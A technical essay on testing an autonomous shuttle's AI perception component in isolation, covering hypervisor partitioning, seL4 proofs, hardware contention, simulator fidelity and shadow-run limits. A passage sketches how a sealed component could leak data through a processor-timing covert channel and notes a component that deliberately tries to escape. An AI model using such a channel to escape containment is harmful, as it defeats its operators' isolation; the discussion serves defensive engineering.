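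A proof of this kind covers only what the model includes. If the model has no clock, the brake controller could wait a full second for the answer "granted" without violating the policy.

The basic definition also wrongly rules out permitted indirect communication. Perception is supposed to influence the brakes, but only through the planner. When engineers test the brake controller's outputs, the purge deletes all of perception's actions, including those whose effects the planner rightly passes on, so a correctly built shuttle would fail the test. Rushby's 1992 report develops a version based on work by Haigh and Young that allows such influence if a permitted intermediary acts in between. Earlier attempts at this had gone wrong, so he set out the proofs in detail and checked the main theorem by machine.

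### Covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. He sorted the leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places the confined program can write to and another program can read, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels are intended outputs, such as a bill for the program's services, in which the program could encode a message. Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody designed to carry information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives system load, locks and power consumption as examples.

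Suppose the shuttle's operator runs the supplier's perception software on an office server, with street recordings as input and no network connection. The supplier's licence-checking tool, which does have a connection, runs on the same server. The perception software could keep the processor busy for a tenth of a second to send a 1 and stay idle for the same time to send a 0, and the tool could read the bits by timing its own work. At ten bits a second, this would leak 4.5 kilobytes an hour, far too slow for video but enough for several hundred number plates.

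Covert channels are hard to close without slowing the system. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in teaching slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought that system designers could close the other two kinds of channel with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To close timing channels, designers would have to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure whether they could, because users also have clocks outside the system.

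There is no reason for an ordinary perception network to send secret messages, so an operator that trusts the supplier could reasonably accept this leak. A component that deliberately tries to escape is a harder case. Sharing hardware also affects safety, because a component that can signal to another by slowing it down can also slow it down by accident.

### How a static partitioning hypervisor separates components

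A static partitioning hypervisor divides a computer into fixed partitions at start-up. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Jailhouse to run a robot's motor control and its perception software on the same chip. Jailhouse starts after Linux has booted and then enforces the partitions.

Suppose the shuttle's computer has four cores. The engineers give two cores and the camera to a partition containing Linux and the perception component. The planner and the brake controller get a partition and a core each. The separation then works as follows:

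1. Dedicated cores. Each partition keeps its own cores for the whole journey. If the perception component enters an endless loop, it uses up only its own two cores, and no scheduler has to take time back from it.

2. Second-stage page tables. A page table converts the addresses that a program uses into locations in memory. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes how ARM processors can do this in two stages. The partition's operating system controls the first table, and the hypervisor controls the second. If the image decoder writes past its buffer, it can damage only the perception partition. Even if a fault in Linux corrupts the first table, the address still has to pass through the second, which contains no entry for the brake controller's memory. The processor stops the write and raises an exception.

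3. Device-access control. Cameras and AI accelerators can write to memory directly, without going through a core, so the cores' page tables can't stop them. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, describe the hardware that fills this gap, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU). It translates and checks each device's requests using separate tables. A camera with a wrong destination address therefore cannot overwrite the brake controller.

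4. Interrupt remapping. A device gets a core's attention by sending an interrupt, which makes the core pause its current work. The hypervisor routes the camera's interrupts to the perception partition's cores only. A broken camera that sends 100,000 interrupts a second then can't keep the brake controller's core busy.

5. Controlled shared memory. The perception component still has to deliver its list, so the hypervisor makes one small region of memory available to both perception and the planner. The perception component writes the list there and sends a "doorbell" interrupt to announce it.

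The hypervisor doesn't check what a partition puts in the shared region. Yen and colleagues therefore add a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to each message, so the receiver can detect corrupted, repeated and stale data. Their system drops a single corrupted message and tries again, but brings the robot to a safe stop if the corruption persists. They have not yet tested these checks by injecting faults. A list with false contents but a valid checksum would still pass, which is why hypervisor-based versions of the Simplex design add a verified controller that can take over.

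All five steps depend on the hypervisor and the hardware working correctly. For this reason, Rushby favours a minimal kernel underneath the partitions in his 1999 report, rather than relying on a large amount of operating-system code.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 kernel, a small operating-system kernel that can also act as a hypervisor, is the best-known attempt to replace that trust with proof. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues used a computer proof checker to prove that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. This rules out buffer overflows inside the kernel, among other things. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so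 the compiler no longer had to be trusted there.

Toby Murray and colleagues, in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), then proved a form of noninterference for the kernel. If the engineers configure the partitions correctly, information can flow between them only along routes the policy allows. For the shuttle, such a proof would be much stronger evidence of isolation than years of testing in which no partition happened to overwrite another.

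The 2013 proof does not cover timing channels, and it assumes a kernel running on one processor core, while the shuttle's computer has four. These proofs also exclude devices that write directly to memory, unless the engineers switch those devices off, trust their drivers or restrict them by other means. The proofs are about seL4's code, so they do not apply to Jailhouse or any other hypervisor. Even with a perfect kernel, the perception component would be unverified and could still slow other software through the hardware they share.

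### Hardware that partitions still share

Rushby writes in *Partitioning and Protection* that shared resources are the channels for interaction. Costa and colleagues point out that static partitioning gives each partition its own memory regions and devices, but the partitions still share the last-level cache, the main memory and the system bus. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the perception component fills the shared cache with image data, it pushes out the brake controller's data, and the controller's core has to fetch them again from the slower main memory. Main memory can also deliver only so much data per second, so requests from different cores queue.

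This is enough to make the brake controller miss a deadline. Suppose it has its own core and must calculate a new brake pressure every millisecond. Running alone, it spends 0.3 milliseconds on arithmetic and another 0.3 milliseconds on 3,000 reads from main memory, at 100 nanoseconds each. It finishes after 0.6 milliseconds, leaving 0.4 milliseconds to spare.

The perception component then starts on a new image. It streams millions of parameters through the shared cache, which pushes out some of the brake controller's data and raises the number of main-memory reads from 3,000 to 4,000. Because the memory is busy, each read now takes 200 nanoseconds. The reads take 0.8 milliseconds in total and the whole calculation takes 1.1 milliseconds, so the brake controller misses its deadline by 0.1 milliseconds. The page tables could not prevent this because every memory access was permitted.

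Holding the old brake pressure for an extra millisecond would be harmless, since a shuttle at five metres per second would travel only five millimetres, but the response to the missed deadline could be much worse. According to AUTOSAR, deadline supervision cannot reliably identify the task at fault, because unrelated tasks may have caused the delay. A watchdog might therefore restart the working brake controller and let the perception component that caused the delay keep running. If the restart took 200 milliseconds, the shuttle would travel a metre without brake control.

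Read literally, the standard's definition of a cascading failure doesn't cover this example unless the engineers have also set a limit on memory traffic and the perception component exceeds it. A cascading failure has to start with a failure, and the component hasn't failed, since it is processing an image correctly and using its own memory. Haworth suspected that the definition might not be exactly what the standard's writers intended.

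Aviation guidance does not have this gap. According to *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), AMC 20-193 defines interference as any change from an application's behaviour in isolation, and an interference channel as any platform feature through which one program could disturb another. Developers must identify the shared resources, assess their effects, and verify a countermeasure for each channel that matters. The shuttle's engineers would benefit from adopting this definition, even though their vehicle is not an aircraft.

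In the example, the engineers could reserve part of the cache for the brake controller. This would keep its reads at 3,000 and its total time at 0.9 milliseconds, even with the slower memory. They could instead limit the perception component's memory traffic. If that kept each read to 150 nanoseconds, the controller could make 4,000 reads and still finish in 0.9 milliseconds. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) presents an addition to a chip's internal connections that does something similar for accelerators, and shows that it restores the performance of time-critical programs on an automotive-grade system. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi et al., 2026) proposes a software approach in which the compiler rearranges memory accesses to reduce contention and Linux controls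 how tasks share resources.

### How large the effects are

#### Control cycles on a robot arm

The numbers in the brake example are invented, and real contention may be milder. Yen and colleagues measured contention on an industrial robot arm. The arm's controller ran a cycle every millisecond on a chip with four application cores and a separate real-time core. They recorded about 1.2 million network messages over ten minutes while perception and other software ran alongside the controller, then replayed the same workload with the partitions in place.

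| Control-cycle timing in *Jiao* | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cycle length | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Deviation that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles more than 50 µs off | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

Partitioning made the timing far steadier, but no cycles were missed even without it. Yen and colleagues counted a cycle as missed if it took longer than two milliseconds. The largest deviation without partitions was about a third of a millisecond, which a controller with enough spare time could absorb. The remaining 32.8 microseconds may come partly from hardware that the partitions still share, though the experiment doesn't separate the causes. It also covers only one type of workload, and ten minutes is too short to learn much about rare delays. For the shuttle,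 the result supports partitioning as a low-overhead way to reduce variation, but it gives no worst-case bound.

#### The unit that checks device access

Costa and colleagues found that the IOMMU, one of the parts that enforces isolation, can itself cause delays. It keeps recent address translations in a small cache because looking them up in memory is slow. On the board they tested, a group of devices shared the 64 entries in the first level of this cache. They had one device make 16-byte transfers while a separate virtual machine flooded the IOMMU with requests from eight other channels.

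A transfer took 185 nanoseconds on average when the device ran alone and 272 to 274 nanoseconds under interference, about 1.47 times as long. The worst case in any configuration was 1.79 times as long. With the IOMMU switched off, the same competing traffic increased the average by only about 5%, so most of the slowdown came from the IOMMU.

The delay was roughly 100 nanoseconds per transfer regardless of size, so interference reduced throughput by about a third for 16-byte transfers but only about 2% for four-kilobyte transfers. Camera images would barely slow down. Short sensor readings for the brake controller would slow more in relative terms, but even a thousand of them in a row would be delayed by only a tenth of a millisecond. Costa and colleagues designed the competing traffic to stress this one unit, so the figures probably overstate the interference an ordinary camera would cause.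 Switching the unit off to save time would be a mistake, because any faulty device could then write anywhere in memory.

#### Two networks on one graphics processor

The graphics processor (GPU) matters most for AI components, because it does the bulk of a neural network's arithmetic. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three ways of sharing a GPU made by NVIDIA:

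- Multi-Process Service combines the work of several programs to reduce switching between them, but does not strictly separate them.
- Multi-Instance GPU divides both the computing units and the memory in hardware, and is available only on certain large GPUs.
- Green Contexts reserve computing units for a program but leave the memory shared.

In one experiment, two copies of the same image-recognition network ran at the same time. The first processed images at the highest rate it could sustain alone, while the second gradually sped up. An image counted as a timeout if the first copy didn't finish it in the allotted time.

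On an A100, a data-centre GPU, hardware partitions kept timeouts close to zero for a medium-sized network, but a larger network still had some timeouts at high rates. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the kind of small computer that might fit in a shuttle, Green Contexts gave each copy of the network its own computing units but did not provide the expected isolation. With both copies running, the device approached its power limit of about 20 watts and cut the GPU's clock speed to nearly half its maximum, so the copies still slowed each other down.

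Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the Orin AGX, which allows up to 50 watts. They kept the same number of computing units per network and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum. Timeouts fell drastically, nearly to the level of the A100's hardware partitions. This supports their explanation, although the larger device's greater memory bandwidth may also have helped. The test was demanding because each network ran at its highest sustainable rate, which left no spare time. A shuttle that processed images at half that rate would tolerate more disturbance.

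Partitioning also slows networks down when the other half of the GPU is idle. On the Orin Nano, the largest network's highest sustainable rate fell from 33 images a second on the whole GPU to 18 on half of it, and a small network's fell from 134 to 79.

An operator who does a shadow run of a new perception component on the shuttle's own GPU, while the old one is still driving, is running two networks side by side, much as Martín and colleagues did. The new component's work could make the old one late in reporting a cyclist. On hardware like the Orin Nano, engineers should measure the old component's timing with the new one running at full load before they let passengers on board.

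### Comparison with a separate computer

Giving the brake controller its own computer removes most of these channels. It would have its own cache and memory, and no hypervisor whose flaws could compromise its separation from the perception component. In the earlier example, it would make 3,000 reads at 100 nanoseconds each and finish in 0.6 milliseconds, whatever the perception component was doing.

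Separate computers still have to exchange information, so they don't prevent communication faults. If perception, the planner and the brake controller all use one network, a perception component that floods it with messages can still block braking requests. Rushby's Gold Standard specifies dedicated lines for this reason. If the computers share a power supply, its failure could also stop them all.

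Giving each function its own processor has drawbacks. In 1999 Rushby counted as many as fifty processors among the major functions of a large airliner, each needing space, power, cooling and maintenance. Separation also made control worse. The autothrottle managed engine thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, but thrust and pitch affect each other, so the two computers kept disrupting each other's control. Yen and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics, where teams used to give motor control its own small processor. As teams added sensors and accelerators, the cost, the wiring and the number of parts that could fail all grew.

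In the shuttle, the brake controller has the strongest case for a separate computer because it needs little processing power and its mistakes are hard to correct. The case for the planner is less clear because it constantly exchanges data with perception. Running the planner in a partition beside the perception component may be enough if the brake controller stops the shuttle whenever the planner's messages stop arriving. A delayed planner would then cause an unnecessary stop, which annoys passengers but is usually much less dangerous than a late stop.

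A sealed run on an office server is physically separate from the shuttle, so contention for the server's resources can't endanger passengers. It can still distort the test, for instance if the copied brake controller misses deadlines because it shares a busy server with the perception component. For a shadow run, the operator can get nearly the same protection by putting the new component on a second onboard computer with its own power supply and sending it a one-way feed of the camera images.

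## How closely the emulated copy must match the real system

Even with perfect isolation, a test can mislead. On an office server, the copied brake controller may meet deadlines that the real one would miss. The conclusions engineers can draw from the emulated copy depend on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the real system in the respects that matter to a given claim. The same copy's fidelity can therefore differ from claim to claim. For example, a copy of the shuttle with crude graphics may be good enough to show that the planner can read the new perception component's messages, but not that the component recognises cyclists at dusk.

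### Popek and Goldberg's conditions

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out when one computer counts as a copy of another for the software running on it. They described a virtual machine as an "efficient, isolated duplicate" of the real one, in the words that *Survey of Server Virtualization* (2013) quotes. *Bao-Enclave* (2022), a paper on isolating software on Arm processors, lists their three conditions:

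- Equivalence: programs run unmodified and behave essentially as they would on the real machine.
- Efficiency: programs run only slightly slower than on the real machine.
- Resource control: the hypervisor controls all the machine's resources and keeps the virtual machines isolated from one another.

Fidelity depends on equivalence rather than resource control, which concerns isolation. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes trap-and-emulate, the usual way to achieve equivalence. The virtual machine's operating system runs without its normal privileges. The processor runs ordinary instructions, such as adding two numbers, directly. When the operating system tries something that affects the whole machine, such as switching off interrupts, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor, which switches off interrupts for that virtual machine only and lets it continue. Popek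 and Goldberg proved that this method works on a conventional computer if every instruction that could change or expose the machine's configuration triggers such a stop.

Their equivalence condition allows differences caused by timing and by the amount of memory and other resources available, because the hypervisor itself uses time and memory. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no software layer on finite hardware can achieve both exact equivalence and zero overhead, and extends the argument to containers and sandboxes.

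The exception matters a great deal for the shuttle. Suppose the perception component skips a camera image if the previous one took more than 100 milliseconds to process. Each image takes 120 milliseconds on the shuttle's computer, so the component skips every second one. On the server, each image takes only 30 milliseconds. Every instruction gives the same result on both machines, so the copy satisfies the equivalence condition, but the component processes every image in the test and would process only half of them on the road.

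The conditions also leave out the physical surroundings. A hypervisor can imitate a camera's interface exactly and still feed the program an unrealistic picture of a street. Equivalence also doesn't determine how far the shuttle rolls after the controller applies the brakes. Engineers therefore need a model of the world as well as a copy of the computer, and separate evidence that the model is accurate.

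### Emulators, simulators, digital twins and test rigs

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of test apparatus that people often confuse. The table applies these distinctions to the shuttle and adds the emulator.

| Apparatus | What it reproduces | What it cannot show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator | The onboard computer, so that the shuttle's software runs unchanged | How the component copes with real streets, or how fast it runs on the real computer |
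| Simulator | Streets, traffic, weather, sensors and the shuttle's movement | Whether real images and real brakes behave like the modelled ones |
| Digital twin | One particular shuttle, kept up to date with data from it | That the shuttle is safe to deploy |
| Software-in-the-loop rig | Simulated surroundings, connected to the software that the shuttle will really use | Timing on the onboard computer |
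| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Simulated surroundings, connected to the real computer, brakes or other parts | Behaviour in conditions that the simulation omits |

Terms for test setups are used in different ways. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for driving a complete car on a real track, and "digital twin" for a simulated model of a car without a live data link. An operator who buys a "digital twin" should therefore ask what it reproduces.

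Higher fidelity can weaken isolation. In a software-in-the-loop rig, a late braking command only changes the simulation, but in a hardware-in-the-loop rig it can move a real part. Singh and colleagues therefore call for emergency stops that work independently of the learned controller. A stop command sent through the shared message queue would not be independent, because a blocked queue would delay it. A digital twin's data link creates a similar problem, because an attacker could use it to reach the real shuttle or to feed the twin false data.

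### From a sandbox result to a claim about the road

Singh and colleagues treat a sandbox as an experiment, which they describe with eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). For a sealed run of the perception component, these would be:

- U, the system under test: the perception component.
- E, the environment: the simulated streets and the copied planner and brake controller.
- B, the boundary: the isolation around the run.
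- C, the controllable inputs: the weather, traffic and faults that engineers can vary.
- M, the measurements: object lists, brake pressures and their timing.
- I, the interventions: the watchdog and any other means of stopping the run.
- A, the preserved evidence: logs, software versions and settings.
- R, the residual risk: whatever the run left untested or uncontained, such as thick fog.

Using the test result to support a claim about deployment requires six kinds of assumption. Engineers have to assume that the copy is accurate where it matters (fidelity), the tests included the relevant situations (coverage), the logs captured what happened (observability), the boundary held (containment), the results carry over to the real campus (transfer), and the right people will review the evidence before anyone acts on it (governance). Writing these assumptions down makes them easier to challenge.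 It also lets engineers identify which one failed if, for example, the component reports a cyclist late on the real shuttle because the shuttle's computer is slow.

To decide how strong a claim the evidence supports, Singh and colleagues grade it on fifteen dimensions, such as timing fidelity and network realism. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong. For a deployment claim *D*, let Rel(*D*) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for *D*, and let *e*(*d*) be the grade on dimension *d*. The highest grade the claim can receive is then

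L(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

Suppose the shuttle stops correctly in 500 simulated encounters with cyclists, and the operator concludes that it will stop for cyclists on campus. Leaving aside whether 500 is enough, the evidence might look like this:

| Dimension the claim needs | Evidence from the test | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and surroundings | Simulated images that engineers compared with real ones, but only in daylight | Moderate |
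| Timing | Measurements on an office server only | Weak |
| Brakes and vehicle movement | A model that reproduces measured stopping distances | Strong |
| Transfer to the real campus | No comparison between simulated and real results | Absent |

The claim is graded Absent, and running 5,000 more simulated encounters would not raise it. Repeating the test on a spare onboard computer could raise timing to Strong, but the claim would stay at Absent because transfer would still be Absent. The engineers could then place a dummy cyclist at thirty spots on the campus, build the same thirty scenes in the simulator, and compare the component's lists. If good agreement raised transfer to Moderate, the claim would also rise to Moderate.

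The operator could also make the narrower claim that the component listed the cyclist throughout the 500 recorded runs. This claim doesn't depend on timing or transfer, so it could be Strong if the records are complete.

Singh and colleagues give a similar example in which a team infers that a driving system is safe on city streets from its success in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They grade that claim Weak because nobody has measured the timing on real hardware or compared the results with real driving. When they graded families of sandboxes against deployment claims, no family reached Strong for sensing, realism of the physical machinery, or transfer.

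These grades are judgments, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether evidence is Weak or Moderate, or about which dimensions a claim needs. The rule also gives a claim with one weak dimension the same grade as a claim with five. Singh and colleagues say that the rule does not give a probability of safety, and that Strong grades on every dimension would not prove a claim. The rule is mainly useful for showing the operator what to measure next. The examples contain no new experiments, which would be needed to find out how often sandbox results carry over to the real system.

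### Disagreement between simulators

If a simulated test reveals something about the driving software, another good simulator should produce the same result. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested this with a pedestrian-warning system and two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find collisions and near misses. It found 400 in each simulator, and Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other.

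PreScan produced 229 unsafe scenarios, in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian. Only 78 of them (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Pro-SiVIC produced 236 unsafe scenarios, and 212 of them (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Including safe scenarios, the simulators gave the same result for 53% of the scenarios from PreScan and 94% of those from Pro-SiVIC. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios engineers choose, as well as on the pair of simulators.

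Much of the disagreement came from how the two simulators moved the car and the pedestrian, not from detection. In 106 of the 151 PreScan scenarios that became safe, this difference in movement meant the two no longer came close to each other. The search also targeted extreme cases, so ordinary crossings would probably show better agreement. Still, the only failure pattern that held in both simulators was that the system missed pedestrians when the car drove at 72 km/h or more, a finding that doesn't apply to a slow campus shuttle.

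Other driving software shows the same problem. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that failed on a road in two simulators but completed it in a third.

Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that repeated runs of one test can give different results even though simulators are supposed to be repeatable, for instance because several programs run at once and their order varies. The software under test can be random too, as with a lift-dispatching system that assigns lifts by randomised search. The shuttle's engineers should therefore run each test several times in one simulator before they attribute a difference to fidelity.

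*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) compared simpler simulators with more detailed ones, using 592 scenarios and two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. For one of the systems, the simpler simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data and used a simplified model of the car's movement. The two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

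These agreement rates make the simpler simulators look better than they were, because most of the agreement was on scenarios that passed in both simulators. Where overall agreement was 78.5%, the simpler simulator caught only 25.4% of the failures that appeared in the detailed one. Where agreement was 62.3%, it caught 11.3%. (The paper's text and a footnote attach these figures to opposite systems, but the arithmetic works only with this pairing.) A simulator that passed every scenario without running it would have agreed with the detailed one about 93% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. When failures are rare, engineers should judge a simulator mainly by the share of failures it catches rather than by its overall agreement rate.

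The simpler simulator would be no use for testing the shuttle's perception component, because it supplies the list of obstacles that the component is supposed to produce, but it could help test the planner. It ran an emergency-braking test only 1.8 times faster than the detailed simulator did.

Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) develops this into "digital siblings", a group of simulators whose results engineers combine. This guards against one simulator's peculiarities, but if no simulator in the group models wet leaves on the road, their agreement is no evidence of how the component would handle them.

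### Disagreement between simulation and physical cars

Stocco and colleagues compared a simulator with a real radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale. Three lane-keeping neural networks drove the car around an indoor track and its simulated counterpart around a copy of that track. The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and corrupted the images with noise, blur, weather effects, changes in brightness and lower resolution.

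Across 285 test configurations, the result was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 58% of cases, worse on the real car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. With blurred images, a network called DAVE-2 succeeded in 15 of 25 drives in simulation but only 7 on the real car. With altered brightness, it succeeded in 7 of 15 drives in simulation and 1 on the real car. Another network, Epoch, did slightly better on the real car overall, with 23 successes out of 95, compared with 18 in simulation.

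An operator mostly wants to know how often a test that passes in simulation fails in reality. Stocco and colleagues found that 25 of 86 drives that succeeded in simulation (29%) failed on the real car. The tests included deliberately corrupted images, which make failures more common, so the 29% is not an estimate for ordinary driving, but it shows how much a detailed copy of even a small indoor track can miss.

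In normal driving, the networks' steering angles did not differ statistically significantly between the two settings, but the car's position on the track did. The real car took sharper turns and corrected its steering more often. Possible causes include noisier images and the delay before the motors respond. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have led the researchers to conclude that the simulator was faithful. The shuttle's engineers could make the same mistake if they compared only object lists and never checked where the shuttle stopped.

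The simulator also overstated some dangers. When Stocco and colleagues tested images altered to fool the networks, the attack did more damage in simulation than on the real car in 16 of 36 configurations, and it never did less. Variation in real images probably disrupted the alterations. A simulator can therefore overstate one danger and understate another. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns especially about understated dangers, because a simulator more benign than reality creates "false confidence".

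The simulator was still useful for deciding which tests to repeat on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the networks were during the 86 successful simulated drives. Repeating only the more uncertain drives would have avoided 51% of the physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures. They set the uncertainty cut-off using the same drives, so the method might do worse on new ones.

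Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for the source of the mismatch by replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step. They compared four arrangements on a small car:

- In full simulation, both the images and the car's movement were artificial.
- In the vehicle-in-the-loop arrangement, a real car moved around a room while its software received simulated images.
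- In mixed reality, the software received real camera images into which the researchers had inserted simulated obstacles.
- In the real-world tests, everything was real.

Mixed reality came closest to the real-world results, and differences in perception affected driving more than differences in movement did. The tests used small cars in tidy indoor rooms, so the balance may differ for a heavy shuttle on wet tarmac, where braking distance varies more. But the result makes sense for a perception component, and it suggests a practical test in which the operator drives the real shuttle on a closed road and inserts a virtual child into its camera images.

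### Why a shadow run lacks feedback

A shadow run uses no artificial images, but it can miss a serious fault because the new component's choices never affect what happens next.

Suppose the shuttle travels at 5 metres per second, and the planner begins braking at 1.5 metres per second squared when an obstacle is 15 metres away. The shuttle needs 8.3 metres to stop. The old component reports cyclists early enough for the planner to brake at that distance, so the shuttle always stops 6.7 metres short of them. The new component first reports a cyclist at 11 metres. It also stops detecting any cyclist closer than 4 metres, because too little of the bicycle fits in the picture.

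In the shadow run, the old component drives the shuttle, so no cyclist comes closer than 6.7 metres. Engineers can see from the log that the new component is late, but they see no sign of the second fault. With the new component in control, the shuttle would start braking 11 metres from the cyclist and still be moving at 2 metres per second at 4 metres. The cyclist would then disappear from the list, and the planner would make the shuttle speed up.

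Researchers call a test without feedback open-loop and a test with feedback closed-loop. Open-loop tests are faster and easier to repeat, so many researchers have hoped that open-loop scores would predict closed-loop driving. The best evidence concerns planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2023 Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between closed-loop driving quality and the usual open-loop score, which measures the distance between a planned path and a human driver's path. The system that won the open-loop part of a planning competition that year drove poorly in closed-loop tests. Li and colleagues then showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic.

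Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven newer systems. They compared path error with closed-loop score using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two scores put the systems in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They report −0.36, but the seven pairs of scores in their table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-worst closed-loop score.

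Scores that measure the consequences of a path do better. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that takes a planned path of four seconds and checks what would happen if the car followed it while all other traffic moved as in the recording. Each item in the score lies between 0 and 1:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A path that causes a collision scores zero, however comfortable it is. A safe path that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. If the car moves very slowly and gets 0.4 for progress, the score falls to 0.75.

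Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between results on NAVSIM and on a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, based on the eight systems with published results on both. The largest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly, which barely affects the open-loop score. The collision item alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on it.

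A correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from eight systems, and the closed-loop results were simulated. It also describes only how the systems rank. An operator has to decide whether a particular component is safe enough, and even the top-ranked system may not be.

The engineers could apply the same idea in a shadow run by feeding the new component's list to a copy of the planner. They could then count how often the copy would have braked later than the real planner, rather than how many objects match the old list. In the example, this would reveal the late braking at eleven metres, but not the loss of cyclists within four metres, because no images of cyclists that close exist. To detect that loss, the engineers need a closed-loop test, either in simulation or with a dummy cyclist on a closed road.

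Statistics can sometimes fill part of the gap. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on clinical AI, recommends silent trials together with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. Off-policy evaluation works only if the records include some decisions that the new rule would also have made. For example, if the old component always made the shuttle brake at fifteen metres, its records can't be used to estimate what would happen if the shuttle braked at eleven.

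### What silent trials of clinical AI have found

Hospitals have far more published experience with shadow runs, or silent trials. *The silent trial* describes a striking case, a model that predicts from images whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance.

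The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. A test on old recordings would probably have missed a recent format change, and so would an emulated copy whose builders didn't know about it. For the shuttle, a similar change might be a camera update that changes how images are compressed.

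The evidence from the field is weaker than one would expect from the number of trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al.) screened 891 articles and found 75 that met its criteria. These evaluations came from 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology. Nearly all the articles gave technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients in the trial, and those that did varied greatly in how thoroughly they checked. The review also found relatively little information on how staff would use the tools.

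Without that check, a silent trial can show that a model runs reliably on live data but not that its outputs are correct. Similarly, if the shuttle's new component reports a cyclist and the old one doesn't, the operator can't tell from the log alone which is correct, and if both miss the cyclist, the log shows no disagreement. Someone has to look at the images, including a sample in which the components agree. Even expert labels can be unreliable. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that pathologists often disagree, and suggests using a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests or patients' later outcomes. People rarely disagree about whether an image shows a cyclist, but they may when all they can see is a dark shape under a tree.

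McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of evidence on how AI performs locally as a major gap in knowledge. A good silent trial in one hospital doesn't show that the model will work in the next, and a good shadow run on one campus is weak evidence that the system will work on another with steeper roads and different lighting.

Silent trials can still inform decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe.

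### Whether a good enough copy is affordable

An emulated copy accurate enough to trust might cost as much as the real system. Even a second shuttle would be a perfect copy of only the vehicle. Testing it would still require streets, weather and pedestrians, and using the real ones would put people at risk. Emulation is therefore useful only if some claims can be tested with an imperfect copy.

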